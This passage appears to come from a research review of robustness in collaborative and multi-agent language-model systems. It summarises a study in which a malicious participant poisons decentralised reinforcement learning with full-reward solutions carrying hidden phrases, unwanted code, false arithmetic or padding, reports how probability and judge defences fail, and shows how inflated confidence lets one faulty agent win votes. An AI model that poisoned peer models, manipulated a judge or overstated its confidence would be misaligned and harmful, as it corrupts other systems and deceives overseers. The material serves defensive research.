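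On the news texts and the three languages, plain averaging made the models worse than training alone did. Trust by predictions did about as well as trust by held-out loss, which needs roughly N times as much extra computation in a group of N models. But on the news texts, trust by predictions did no better than training alone. ChatGPT wrote the shared text for that experiment because there was too little real news to spare, which may have made the comparison less informative.

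Basing trust on parameter similarity performed much like plain averaging because the weights were nearly equal. This is partly due to the formula, since even a user whose parameters had a cosine similarity of zero with the truster's would get 37% of the weight that the truster gives itself.

The experiments included no malicious users, and the paper leaves detecting them to future work. In the best-performing scheme, users earn trust with their predictions but then contribute parameter updates, so a malicious user could send sensible predictions together with a harmful update. Parameter updates have none of the limits that make soft labels relatively safe.

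### Poisoned solutions in decentralised reinforcement learning

Language models can also exchange whole solutions to a set of problems, as they do in decentralised reinforcement learning. Each participant scores all the solutions, usually by checking the final answer or running software tests, and trains its own model on them. The group has true answers to check against, but these checks cover only a small part of each text.

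*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested what a malicious participant can achieve under these conditions. One of four participants sent solutions that earned the full reward but contained something unwanted. The reward applies to the whole solution, so the honest models learned the unwanted part along with the rest. Most of the experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters.

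The researchers tried two defences. In the *probability check*, each participant runs every incoming solution through its own model and rejects it if any token (a word or part of a word) is not among the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. In the *judge check*, a separate language model with 14 billion parameters checks each solution, and any solution it labels malicious receives no reward.

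| Unwanted behaviour | Result without a defence | Probability check | Judge check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% success within about 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Unwanted code | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false arithmetic step | About 90% success | Failed | Failed at first, but the honest models unlearned the error after about round 50 |
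| Needlessly long solutions | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

The probability check misses the false arithmetic because a small model assigns the wrong number a fairly high probability. It also requires all participants to run the same model, so it does not suit a mixed group. Neither check can distinguish a padded solution from one that is legitimately long, so Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting length instead.

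Another drawback is that the judge accepted only about 75% of a set of good honest solutions, along with 4% of solutions containing the irrelevant phrase. When it had to decide without first writing out its reasoning, it accepted 95% of the honest solutions but also 86% of the ones with the phrase. A larger judge was not reliably better. One with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of the solutions with the phrase. The participants' own models worked poorly as judges.

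Trust weights based on final answers would not have stopped these attacks, because the malicious solutions had the right answers. Blagoev and colleagues also advise against discarding solutions with unusual rewards, since a correct solution may be the outlier early in training. They did not test attackers that tried to evade the defences. They acknowledge that an attacker might write text that manipulates the judge, and leave that test to later work.

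### Weighted voting with faulty members

In several recent systems, language-model agents vote on an answer even though some of them are faulty. The agents do not train on the result, so a bad vote spoils one answer but does not change the models. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) weights votes by confidence. Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and counts supporters only to break ties.

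This can give a single agent more power than a majority. If four agents answer "12" with a confidence of 0.8 and a faulty one answers "15" with a confidence of 1, all four switch to "15" in the first step. Even if they did not, "15" would win on average confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises the method for assuming that faulty agents report their confidence honestly. It proposes that the receiving agent calculate the confidence instead, and combines this with LeBlanc and colleagues' rule for discarding extreme values. A faulty agent then can't set its own confidence, though a receiver that makes the same mistake may still rate the answer highly.

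Other systems have agents assess the content of the answers. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) sets each model's weight by the quality of its answers and its past trustworthiness, and updates both after every round. The model that starts a round assigns the weights, so a malicious model could presumably manipulate them when its turn comes.

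In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), separate evaluator agents score every answer. The paper reports higher accuracy than voting systems that accept a proposal once half or two thirds of the agents support it. But for simplicity, it assumes that those systems always settle on a middle-ranked answer, such as the third- or fourth-best of seven. The reported advantage depends partly on this assumption and could be smaller against a real vote.
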